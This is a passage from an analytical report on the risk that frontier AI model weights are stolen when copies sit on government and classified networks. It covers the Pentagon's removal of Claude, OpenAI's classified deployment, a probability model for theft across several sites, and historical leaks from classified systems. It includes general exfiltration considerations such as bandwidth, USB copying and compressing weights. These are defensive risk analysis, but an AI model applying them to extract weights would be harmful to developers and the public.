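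Like Claude Gov's risk scores, a classifier would not detect someone copying the weights file. The cleared engineers are more promising, because people who work with a system every day may notice that something is wrong. But OpenAI described their job as helping the government and improving safety, and did not mention guarding the weights. They also add to the number of people with access whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. Each classifier update has to cross into the classified environment, which gives an attacker inside OpenAI another route to try.

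OpenAI published excerpts of the contract, mostly about permitted uses. It did not say who administers the machines, what logs OpenAI receives, whether its classifiers can block a request or only report it, or who would investigate a suspected theft. It also did not say what happens to the weights when the agreement ends. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Termination would end the Pentagon's right to use the model, but the weights would remain on the host's machines until the host deleted them.

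The agreement does not cover the whole Pentagon. OpenAI said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement, and its terms could be quite different. The account above comes from OpenAI's February statement, written the day after the deal, which described how the deployment would work. By September the military was using OpenAI's models in classified systems, but that statement remains the main public evidence about the company's safety stack there.

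The table compares who has each power on Anthropic's commercial service and in the two classified arrangements.

| Power | Claude on the commercial service | Claude Gov on defence networks | OpenAI's models under the February 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | Anthropic | The host and the Pentagon; Anthropic sees neither prompts nor risk scores | OpenAI sees something through its classifiers and cleared staff; the extent is unpublished |
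| Changing the model | Anthropic | Anthropic trains new versions; cloud providers and the Pentagon approve them | OpenAI updates the classifiers; the approval process for new weights is unpublished |
| Switching it off | Anthropic | The host or the Pentagon | The host (inferred); whether OpenAI can also do so is unpublished |
| Recovering or destroying the weights | Anthropic and its cloud suppliers | The host (inferred); no published terms | The host (inferred); no published terms |

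### The removal of Claude from defence networks

The Pentagon used its power to switch Claude off in 2026, but the shutdown was not immediate. On 27 February, Trump gave departments that depended on Claude six months to phase it out. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, or by the start of September.

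Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. If Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon would have lost the company's help and any new model versions, but the models already installed would have kept running.

The removal was slow because the military and its contractors had built other software around Claude. In February, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, relayed an estimate that it would take at least three months. Operators would have to rearrange the data they fed to the models and check that the replacements worked as the military expected. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that everything on the Maven Smart System, the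 military data platform that Palantir runs, had moved months earlier. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had by then stopped using Anthropic's products, later than planned because Claude was in so many systems.

Michael's 90% is the share of the Pentagon's work done by software that used to send its requests to Claude and now sends them to another company's model. It doesn't measure how many copies of the Claude weights remain, since the Pentagon could move all of its work and still have every copy on disk.

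#### Two courts, two laws

The courts reached opposite results because Hegseth had used two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the designation under that law in March and set it aside in August, after finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Her rulings left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another supplier's model.

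The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which Congress sent challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The designation under that act stayed in force throughout, and the court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

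Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the judges. This reasoning did not require them to find that Anthropic could reach into a defence network. An installed copy soon falls behind newer models, and the developer's remaining power over the Pentagon is that a customer who wants to keep up must return to it.

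The ruling may also discourage developers from keeping more control. The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny its function, whatever the motive. A developer that could monitor and stop its model on a defence network would seem to fit that description better than Anthropic did. OpenAI's safety stack might fit it too, although the Pentagon accepted the stack from OpenAI, which had agreed to the Pentagon's main contract term. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too. A developer that wanted access to the host's security logs to detect a theft would have to weigh that risk.

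### Whether anyone deleted the weights

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly what happened to the Claude weights on classified networks. Lin's summary of the 180-day order covers removing products from systems, networks and procurement lists, but does not mention deleting the weights or proving that they were deleted.

Officials used "remove" loosely. When civilian agencies carried out Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to "pull Claude off the website". Those steps are enough for a service that runs on somebody else's servers, as most of these probably did, but they would not delete weights stored on a classified network.

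The Pentagon's stated worry gave it little reason to do more than stop running Claude. Michael feared that the model would stop working or misbehave during an operation, and neither can happen if nobody runs it. But an unused copy may be easier to steal if administrators stop paying attention to it.

Hosts may have had reasons to keep the weights. Lin's rulings protected Anthropic's business with other agencies, so if an agency outside the Pentagon used the same installation in a classified cloud, the provider would have needed to leave it running. Lawyers on either side might have wanted to preserve a model whose behaviour was at issue in court. Hosts could also have forgotten to delete backups. But a provider ordered to remove Anthropic's products may have erased everything, which would have freed a lot of expensive storage.

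The question of who controls a copy arises again with each new version. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. A host that kept each old version in case the new one failed could now hold several.

Getting the weights back would give a developer little assurance, because a returned drive doesn't prove that the host kept no other copy. The most a developer can realistically obtain is destruction, with a witness or a signed certificate. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude, so Anthropic staff with security clearances may have watched some of the deletions, if there were any. Otherwise, without a technical way to disable a copy remotely, Anthropic would have to take the host's word that the weights were deleted.

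### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude and threatened to exclude it from defence work if it refused. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence, and compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

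Compulsion would have changed very little in practice for the copies already on defence networks, because the Pentagon and its contractors had the weights and Anthropic could not detect or stop a breach of its terms. The act would have given the Pentagon legal permission to do what it could already do. It mattered more for things the Pentagon did not already have, such as the next version, a model retrained to refuse less, or the help of Anthropic's engineers.

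The Pentagon spent three months negotiating to remove the restrictions when it could have quietly ignored them. Michael objected that, under an offer Anthropic made in December 2025, officials would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception. So the contract constrained an agency that cared about its legal position. It gave Anthropic some control over how the government used Claude, but it would not stop someone from stealing the model's weights.

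Hegseth chose exclusion instead of invoking the act, so no court ruled on whether the act can force a developer to hand over weights or train a model to order. The episode showed that the host, and the government behind it, have practical control over an installed copy. It did not settle how far the government can compel a developer to supply the next one.

The government can restrict who uses a model even if the developer keeps every copy on its own servers. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company suspended them. The government did not need to hold the models' weights to do this. Anthropic still ran the service and could monitor its own systems for signs of theft.

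## How much an extra copy adds to the chance of theft

A thief who succeeds at one site has the weights, even if every other site held out. The total risk is therefore easiest to work out from the chance that all the sites keep their copies safe. If site i has a probability pᵢ of losing the weights in a given year, it keeps them with probability 1 − pᵢ. When the sites are independent, meaning that a theft at one makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that they all keep the weights is the product of those terms. The chance of at least one theft is the remainder:

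P(at least one theft) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

No public source gives reliable values for these probabilities. The 2024 RAND report comes closest, with scores for how likely a single operation is to succeed using each attack vector against a company with basic protections. But its lowest score covers every chance of success up to 20%, so it can't distinguish a fairly safe site from a very safe one. The figures below illustrate how the risks combine and are not estimates for any real developer or agency.

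### A worked example

Suppose the core weights have a 20% chance of theft in a year and each of five government copies has a 2% chance. The chance that all five copies stay safe is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. Multiplying that by the 80% chance that the core weights stay safe gives 72.3%. The five copies therefore raise the chance of at least one theft from 20% to 27.7%.

If the developer hardens its own systems until the core risk is only 1%, the same five copies raise the total risk to 10.5%. They now add 9.5 percentage points instead of 7.7, because a thief who takes a government copy is less likely to have the core weights already. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the government sites.

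Insiders alone could account for a figure like 2%. For SL3, RAND suggests limiting the ability to copy the weights to 20 people. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of copying the weights for a thief, and could do it alone, the site's yearly risk from them would be 2.0%. RAND also recommends requiring several people to approve each copy, which would lower that risk.

Government work can offset the risk from the extra copies if it makes the core weights safer, for instance through security inspections. To bring the total in the first example back to 20%, the core risk has to fall from 20% to about 11.5%, a cut of more than two-fifths, because 88.5% multiplied by 90.4% is 80%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points, with five government copies at 2% each.

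| Core risk before government work | Chance of any theft with five copies and no hardening | Core risk needed to offset the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.8% | 44.7% |
| 20% | 27.7% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10.5% | Impossible |

A developer with poor security can therefore offset the risk from the copies most easily. If its core risk starts at 50%, it needs to remove only about a tenth of that risk. A developer that starts below 9.6% can't offset the copies at all, because the copies together carry a 9.6% risk. The leading developers are at or below SL3, so the upper rows are probably closer to the present.

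The result also depends on how well the hosts protect their copies. If each government copy in the 20% case had a 4% risk instead of 2%, the core risk would have to fall to 1.9% to keep the total from rising. If the risk per copy were above about 4.4%, the total would be higher than at the start even with a perfectly secure core.

### An attacker with one attempt

The formula assumes that adding a site leaves the risk at the others unchanged, as if thieves had enough people and money to try them all. An attacker with only one attempt would choose the weakest site. If an attempt on the core would succeed 20% of the time and an attempt on a government copy 2%, that attacker targets the core, and the chance of theft is 20% whether there are five government copies or none. If an attempt on the core would succeed only 1% of the time, the attacker targets a government copy instead, and the chance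 of theft rises from 1% to 2%.

The independent formula better suits a leading cyber power running standard (OC4) operations, since it conducts more than 100 a year and could easily attack six sites. RAND points out that each further attack also costs it much less than the first, because it has already paid for the tools and infrastructure. A billion-dollar OC5 operation is closer to the single attempt, since even a major power would have to choose its target.

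An insider, such as an administrator at Los Alamos, can probably steal only the copy at their own site, so each new site adds potential thieves. The risk from insiders grows roughly as the formula describes, even if no foreign state makes more than one attempt.

To choose the weakest site, an attacker also has to know which one it is. Governments keep the defences of classified networks secret, so a foreign intelligence service might use its one attempt on the wrong site. But foreign services already try to enter those networks to steal documents, and a spy who got in could find the weights without having planned to steal them.

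If an attacker makes only one attempt, a government copy does not raise the chance of theft as long as it is at least as hard to steal as the core weights. Government copies could meet that standard, because the SL5 sites that RAND recommends for national security work would be far better protected than the developers are now. Even under the formula that treats the risks as independent, five sites with a 0.1% risk each would raise a total risk of 20% to only 20.4%.

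### Weaknesses that several sites share

Real sites are rarely independent, because they buy the same chips, run the same software and depend on the same suppliers. RAND describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers revealed in January 2024. It let one program read data, possibly including model weights, that another had left in a graphics chip's memory. An attacker who found such a flaw first could use it wherever the affected chips ran. RAND cites research in which outsiders took a median of five years to find a flaw that an attacker's developers had already discovered.

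If each site's own risk stays the same, shared weaknesses reduce the added exposure. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that one shared flaw opens all six sites, and that the 20% and 2% figures already include this 1%. The total risk is then 24.0% instead of 27.7%, because a thief who can use the flaw to take a government copy can also use it to take the core weights. With the hardened core, the total is 5.9% instead of 10.5%. The core risk also has to fall less to break even, from 20% to 15.8%.

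If the risk at each site is fixed, the total risk is at least the risk at the weakest site and at most the sum of the risks at all sites. The range is 20% to 30% in the first example and 2% to 11% with the hardened core. The lower ends match the results for an attacker with one attempt. The formula for independent risks gives answers near the upper ends, so it probably overstates how much risk government copies add when the sites have a lot in common.

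But a government copy can also create a new weakness in the developer's own systems. Someone has to prepare each new version and send it to the host, and an attacker who controlled that process might steal the weights before they left the developer. If this raised the core risk from 20% to 22%, the total risk would be 29.5%, assuming the risks are independent.

Using varied equipment makes it less likely that one flaw exposes every site, but it also gives attackers more designs to search for weaknesses. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that AI companies now run their models on chips from several makers, with different security architectures, and argues that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre. This extends the weakest-site argument to hardware, and it applies to commercial copies as much as to government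 ones.

### Replicas and hosting parties

Replicas run by the same administrators are an extreme case of shared weakness. In the earlier example, 20 people can each copy the weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing so for a thief. The annual insider risk is 2.0% whether they look after ten replicas or a thousand. If a second organisation receives the weights and gives 20 of its own staff the same access, the risk rises to 3.9%.

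A copy in another data centre run by the same cloud provider adds an intermediate amount of risk, most of it physical. The site has its own guards, technicians and doors, which give a thief new ways to reach the hardware. But its software and many of its remote administrators are probably the same, so the digital risk hardly grows. A new hosting party usually brings new software and administrators as well as a new site, along with its own hiring practices, suppliers and mistakes. Its managers could also order staff to ignore the rules.

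Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, raised that last possibility about commercial hosts in November 2025. He argued that a developer's weights can be no more secure than its computing providers, and that a team with senior backing at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could extract Claude's weights from a machine in its own building. He thought an attempt unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider one worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

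Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company applied its security standard to cloud environments without exceptions. A commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

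Both arguments have some force. Amazon's design should stop an ordinary administrator from logging in and copying the file, but it is less reassuring against a skilled team that can open the machine. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) found that the commercial threat models for current AI chips exclude physical attacks, which supports Habryka on the narrower point. The same weakness would matter at a government site, where the host also controls the building.

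### How many parties host leading models in 2026

The public record of where model weights are held is best for Claude. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry as outside cloud services that offer its models. Customers can choose a "global" connection, which sends each request to whichever region has spare capacity. Machines in several regions must already hold the weights to answer without delay. Habryka inferred from the list of regions that offered Claude that the weights sat in many data centres belonging to all three companies. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies appear to publish how many data centres hold the weights.

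The company that owns the machines doesn't always run the model, but on Bedrock Amazon does both. According to Amazon's documentation, quoted in an answer to the 2024 support forum question *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, developers upload their models to an escrow account at Amazon and can't see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. If that is still the arrangement, Anthropic can see about as little of Claude on Bedrock as it can of Claude Gov on a defence network.

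Anthropic keeps more control over the software on Microsoft's Foundry than on Bedrock, although Microsoft's staff can reach the hardware. Microsoft announced in June 2026 that Claude was generally available on Foundry, "hosted on Azure", and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic itself operates the model. InfoQ (2026) confirms that this is true of every hosting option on Foundry. Amazon has a similar new product, Claude Platform, which AWS (2026) describes as a service that Anthropic operates, with customers' data outside Amazon's security boundary.

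By this count, at least four organisations have staff who administer Claude or can physically reach machines that hold it: Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The weights may be less tightly controlled than that suggests, because researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

Much less is public about OpenAI's hosts beyond Microsoft and Los Alamos.

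How much a government copy adds to the chance of theft depends on who already holds the weights. If Amazon runs Claude Gov in a classified region, the site has separate buildings and cleared staff, but Amazon already holds commercial Claude weights and probably uses much of the same software in both places. Los Alamos was a new host for OpenAI. If both are equally well protected, a copy there adds more risk than another copy at a provider that already holds the weights.

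Customised models may start with far fewer copies. According to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026), a customised model is available by default only in the region and account where the customer created it, and the customer has to copy it to use it anywhere else. A version customised this way for one agency might exist at a single site, so adding a second site would be a much larger change than it would be for the commercial model.

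### RAND's advice to keep copies together

From SL2 upwards, RAND advises centralising copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and calls this critical because many other protections depend on it. Because a security team can't monitor copies it has forgotten, the SL2 benchmark also says developers should either prevent untracked copies or regularly search their networks for them. Weights suit this approach better than most secrets do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast them with research ideas, which are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories.

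RAND's advice allows more than one copy. At SL3, it permits a small number of centrally managed locations, with separate copies for training, research and serving customers. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new full copy. SL4 also allows several protected sites, as long as each has its own strict limits on what can leave.

RAND's examples of neglected copies involve ordinary data rather than model weights. A thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had kept records of 17.5 million people, and attackers accessed Uber's user data through backups outside its main systems. An old model version forgotten on a government host would pose a similar risk.

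RAND is stricter, and less consistent, about copies held by other organisations. Its SL3 benchmark prohibits third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 bars third parties from the protected site. Read literally, these rules exclude the arrangement at Los Alamos, where a contractor runs the machines. Yet RAND also says its benchmarks have to cover five settings, one of which is "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

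RAND's SL5 benchmark suggests how to reconcile the two. RAND expects every deployed copy, including those on other organisations' premises, to sit inside a sealed hardware module that can run the model but can't release the weights. The host could then use the model without being able to read its weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI models in 2024, and it was still a goal in 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that experts had ranked its development eighth in importance among the field's tasks.

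Some government copies are hosted in more secure places than the commercial ones, judging by RAND's advice for SL3. RAND tells developers who use a cloud to choose a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, which serves US government customers, and "not standard AWS".

Researchers who work on arms-control-style agreements for AI give similar advice for a different reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others. Inspectors who want to know how a model is used have to monitor every site that runs it, so each additional site makes their job harder.

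### Whether many copies are unavoidable

Developers can object that a company with customers worldwide can't serve them from a handful of sites, because it needs enough chips to meet demand and some customers insist that their data stay in their own region. RAND accepts that common uses require models to be available online at all times. If the weights must be in many data centres anyway, a few government copies may seem too small a change to worry about.

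The objection is largely right for a widely sold model with weak core security, as the first row of the table suggests. But the number of copies matters less to a thief than how well the worst-protected one is guarded. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, written with help from security staff at AI companies, lets a developer spread its SL5 network over several locations. Each group of machines that can read the weights must stay within one building, and every building must meet the full standard. The developer must use encrypted drives to move anything as large as the weights between buildings. A government site that met the same conditions could be part of such a network.

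They also question how long serving customers will be the main use of the best models. They expect more of a frontier model's value to come from work inside the company, especially automated AI research, and they designed their network for that work. The network has no outside connections, so it couldn't run a public service. A developer could sell an older or weaker model from many data centres while keeping its strongest one at a few sites.

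Government copies would matter most for the strongest model. Anthropic had not released Mythos when the NSA was reportedly using it, so its weights may have been stored in far fewer places than those of Anthropic's publicly available models. If the NSA had its own copy, it could have been one of only two or three organisations with the weights.

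## How well classified networks have kept their own secrets

The worked example above used a 2% annual chance of theft for each government copy only to show how the risks combine. Governments have kept secrets on isolated networks for decades, and their record gives some idea of whether 2% is too high or too low. The public part of that record is mostly American, and it concerns documents and hacking tools, not model weights.

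### What an air gap changes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a remote attacker gets into a server whose outbound traffic the developer limits to one megabyte per second, copying the file out takes a million seconds, or more than eleven days, and the security team could spot the traffic on any of those days. The attacker can shorten this by compressing the weights first; halving the file's size halves the time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this danger.

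That paper assumes the thief is outside the building and so can't copy the weights onto a USB drive. On an air-gapped network, a remote thief has no connection to send the file through, but someone inside the building could copy a terabyte onto a pocket-sized drive in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second.

The security of a site isolated from the internet depends on who may enter the machine room, whether the machines accept unfamiliar drives, and whether anyone checks what leaves the building. Staff also have to break that isolation regularly to bring in documents, software updates and new model versions. Isolation keeps out most criminals who work over the internet. The main remaining threats are employees and foreign intelligence services, which can recruit an employee, tamper with equipment or get an infected drive carried inside.

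### Losses from classified systems

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the program on it spread through unclassified and classified military networks before anyone noticed. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the incident in *Foreign Affairs* two years later. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called it the most significant breach of US military computers to date. He did not say whether the program had sent anything out. Getting model weights out of an isolated network would be harder than getting a program in, because the program could send out only what fits on the drives that people happen to carry.

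The Pentagon banned flash drives that November and kept the ban for more than a year, but the ban did not cover compact discs. In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied files from the Secret network onto rewritable discs and gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 of them. The files included a quarter of a million diplomatic cables, which came to 1.6 gigabytes, according to The Guardian. A terabyte of weights is about 600 times larger. Pentagon officials told the Senate in March 2011 that they had since blocked copying to removable media on about 88% of the machines on the Secret network. The rest could still copy files because their users needed to.

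Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA systems in Hawaii, left in 2013 with many Top Secret files. The House Intelligence Committee later put the total at 1.5 million documents, though journalists received far fewer. The NSA started a programme to prevent another theft. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people who could download and transfer Top Secret data, and did not consistently lock its server racks, according to a redacted copy of the findings that The New York Times obtained.

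In August 2016, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking material home for about 20 years. Investigators seized some 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. Prosecutors never accused him of passing any of it on. But if even one terabyte came from classified systems, he had taken out as much data as a model with a trillion weights takes up.

In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. North Korean hackers used it in May 2017 to spread WannaCry, ransomware that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. A month later, Russian military hackers built it into the NotPetya malware, which the White House estimated did more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. Microsoft had issued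 a patch in March, so owners who installed it promptly were safe from EternalBlue, but there is no equivalent defence for stolen weights. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. The NSA reportedly ran such tools from servers outside its own networks, so they may not have been taken from a classified system.

The CIA's loss of its own hacking tools is the closest precedent for a theft of weights. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer who had held administrator rights, took backup copies of the tools in the spring of 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing them as "Vault 7" in March 2017. In October 2017, an internal CIA task force concluded that day-to-day security had become "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable media and had not isolated most of its sensitive tools from one another. Because the system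 did not monitor user activity, the task force could determine only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. At one byte per weight, 34 terabytes is the size of 34 models with a trillion weights each.

The task force also wrote that the CIA did not know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. It added that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not know.

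Agencies have tightened their controls since then, and a later case is weak evidence that this worked. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician with Top Secret access, posted secrets to chat groups on Discord in 2022 and 2023. He typed out passages and later photographed printed pages, methods that could not capture a terabyte of model weights. Bulk copying may have become too difficult, but he may also never have tried it.

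### Intrusions at the nuclear agency

The NNSA, which oversees Los Alamos, has disclosed two intrusions in recent years, both on systems with outside connections. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid code in updates to SolarWinds network software, and thousands of organisations installed them. The Energy Department said the code had reached its business networks but had not affected the NNSA's national security functions. In July 2025 hackers used a newly discovered flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to the Chinese state. The department said the hackers had affected very few of its systems and that it knew of no loss of classified information.

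The department made both statements within days of discovering the intrusions, when investigators rarely know everything. If the statements were correct, the air gap kept out capable states twice. But both intrusions were part of broad campaigns against anyone who used the software, so they don't show what happens when a state targets one classified system.

Los Alamos has also lost classified files to an insider. In October 2006, police responding to a call at a mobile home in the town found classified documents, some on a USB drive. A subcontractor's employee had taken them home from a job digitising the laboratory's records. The Energy Department's inspector general found that the laboratory had left computer ports open, which let people copy classified files. The department fined the laboratory's former manager, the University of California, $3 million. Triad has managed the laboratory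 only since 2018, so the case is weak evidence about how the laboratory now protects OpenAI's weights on Venado.

| Case | Who had access | Classified system? | How the loss came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected flash drive, 2008 | A foreign intelligence agency, through someone's drive | Yes | Government analysts found the program |
| Manning, 2010 | An ordinary user | Yes, Secret | Manning confided in a hacker, who told the authorities |
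| Snowden, 2013 | An administrator | Yes, Top Secret | Newspapers published the documents |
| Martin, to 2016 | A contractor | Yes | The FBI searched his home |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | Unknown | Unknown | The group published the tools |
| Vault 7, 2016 | An engineer with administrator rights | Yes | WikiLeaks published the tools |
| Teixeira, 2022–23 | A support technician | Yes, Top Secret | His posts spread to other websites |
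| Energy Department, 2020 | Russian intelligence, through a software update | No, according to the department | A security company that was also a victim found the code |
| NNSA, 2025 | Hackers, through a SharePoint flaw | No, according to the department | Security companies noticed attacks on many customers |

Official testers, who attack government networks with permission, have also been critical. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote in a summary of its 2022 assessments that skilled attackers readily evade the defences around a network. It added that years of its tests support the assumption that adversaries have already breached the department's networks. The summary did not separate classified networks from the rest. DOT&E was also short of people who could imitate a foreign state's hackers, so real attackers may do better than its testers did.

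CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, staged a similar attack on a federal civilian agency and found that the target's controls could not adequately prevent or detect the intrusion (CISA, 2024). The target also failed to collect, keep and analyse its logs properly. The same failure at a site with model weights would be serious, because a developer in Anthropic's position relies on the host's logs to learn of a theft. Classified networks have stricter rules, but the CIA system that Schulte stole from was classified and had no user monitoring.

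### From documents to weights

Weights should be easier to guard than documents, because hardly anyone needs the file. Manning's job, like a great many others, required reading documents on the Secret network. The scientists who use o3 on Venado need only its answers. Manning's case therefore has little relevance to weight theft. Snowden's and Schulte's cases are more relevant because both men were administrators, and administrators have to be able to handle the weights too.

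A thief also needs the whole file. A tenth of an agency's documents contains a tenth of its secrets, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* treats part of a model as far less valuable than all of it. Needing a complete copy hinders slow, piecemeal leaks more than it hinders a determined insider, as Martin's 50 terabytes suggest.

The motives for stealing model weights would also differ. Manning and Snowden wanted the public to read what they took. Fewer people would risk prison to publish a file of numbers, although someone who believes that powerful AI should belong to everyone might. A person recruited by a foreign service would publish nothing, which makes the theft harder to discover and may make the person harder to catch.

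The public cases are a skewed sample. Most of the large losses in the table came to light because someone published what they had taken, so thefts by foreign intelligence services that kept quiet are largely missing, and the true number of losses is higher than the known one. But sites that kept their secrets don't make the news, so anyone who reads only about Snowden and Vault 7 will overestimate how often a typical classified system fails.

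The chance of theft from a single classified system can be estimated only roughly, because the number of comparable systems is secret. Between 2008 and 2017 the NSA and the CIA had at least three known bulk losses from classified systems: Snowden's, Martin's and Schulte's. Three losses in 20 agency-years is a rate of about 15% per agency per year. But a model's weights sit on one system, and each agency has many. If each had ten systems as tempting as the ones that were breached, the rate per system was 1.5% a year. If each had a hundred, it was 0.15%.

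Choosing two agencies because they failed raises this method's estimate, while ignoring undiscovered thefts lowers it. A sensible starting guess for the risk of theft is about 1% a year at a well-run classified site and several per cent at one run as the CIA ran its tool network. The 2% in the worked example is therefore reasonable, if slightly pessimistic. A 0.1% risk would require better protection than the NSA and the CIA managed in that decade, unless the agencies had a very large number of comparable systems.

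### Whether a nuclear laboratory deters thieves

CSIS argues that partnerships between AI companies and the national laboratories raise the risk by giving attackers more places to try, because data moves among many organisations with uneven security. It argues that they also lower the risk by making the laboratory more dangerous for a foreign state to attack.

A foreign service might enter a laboratory's network only to copy a commercial AI model, but the US government could mistake the intrusion for reconnaissance of its nuclear weapons. It might then retaliate severely for an intrusion that would normally bring a mild response, or none because nobody could prove who did it. A state that foresees this has much more reason not to try to steal the weights. CSIS treats this deterrent effect as a benefit but also as a risk, since the same misunderstanding could start a crisis if the attack goes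 ahead.

Past behaviour gives this argument limited support. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the Energy Department's networks in 2020 as part of the SolarWinds campaign, and the United States responded to the whole campaign by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats. That response probably did not deter intrusions into the laboratories' unclassified networks. Deterrence might work better for the classified networks, because an intrusion there would be harder to pass off as ordinary spying, but no public case has tested this.

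The US government has also not said how it would respond to the theft of model weights. Gekker and colleagues point out that attackers may therefore reasonably see the risk of stealing AI assets as acceptable. The experts they consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important task in AI security. The paper recommends a short public warning backed by detailed, mostly classified plans, with sanctions and diplomatic consequences among the responses. This doesn't contradict CSIS, because the deterrent at a nuclear laboratory comes from the weapons work nearby, regardless of AI policy. That deterrent is much weaker for a copy in a classified cloud region with no nuclear work nearby, or in the developer's own data centre.

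Deterrence doesn't stop an employee with private motives, who isn't weighing the risk of war, or a foreign service that is confident of staying hidden. Such a service may think it is less likely to be detected if it recruits one administrator than if it breaks in over a network.

CSIS expects thieves to turn to softer targets as laboratories become harder to enter. Its main example is the American Science Cloud, a planned system for sharing the laboratories' scientific data with companies and universities. Each new partner would be another way in, and attackers could take valuable data from industry without breaching the NNSA. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has already reached high-value targets this way, using stolen access keys and cloud accounts. The softest target for stealing model weights may be the developer, in which case a copy at Los Alamos adds little risk.

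### The public record of weight thefts

By early December 2026, no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights had become public. Bengio and colleagues had also found none a year earlier, but they noted that attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including by getting into Microsoft's email systems.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In the best-known leak, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

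In both cases the weights leaked from a recipient's copy, without a break-in at the developer. That supports the worry about extra copies more directly than anything in the history of classified networks. But the recipients' security was much weaker than a classified site's. Meta sent its weights to researchers who had filled in a form, and neither developer treated its model as something to protect from foreign states.

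The incidents that became public in 2026 stopped short of stolen weights:

- In April, outsiders got access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released to only a few companies. techyes' *Anthropic mythos unauthorized users access security* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they made "an educated guess" at its online location, using details from a breach at another company. They used the model through a vendor's systems, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had gone further.
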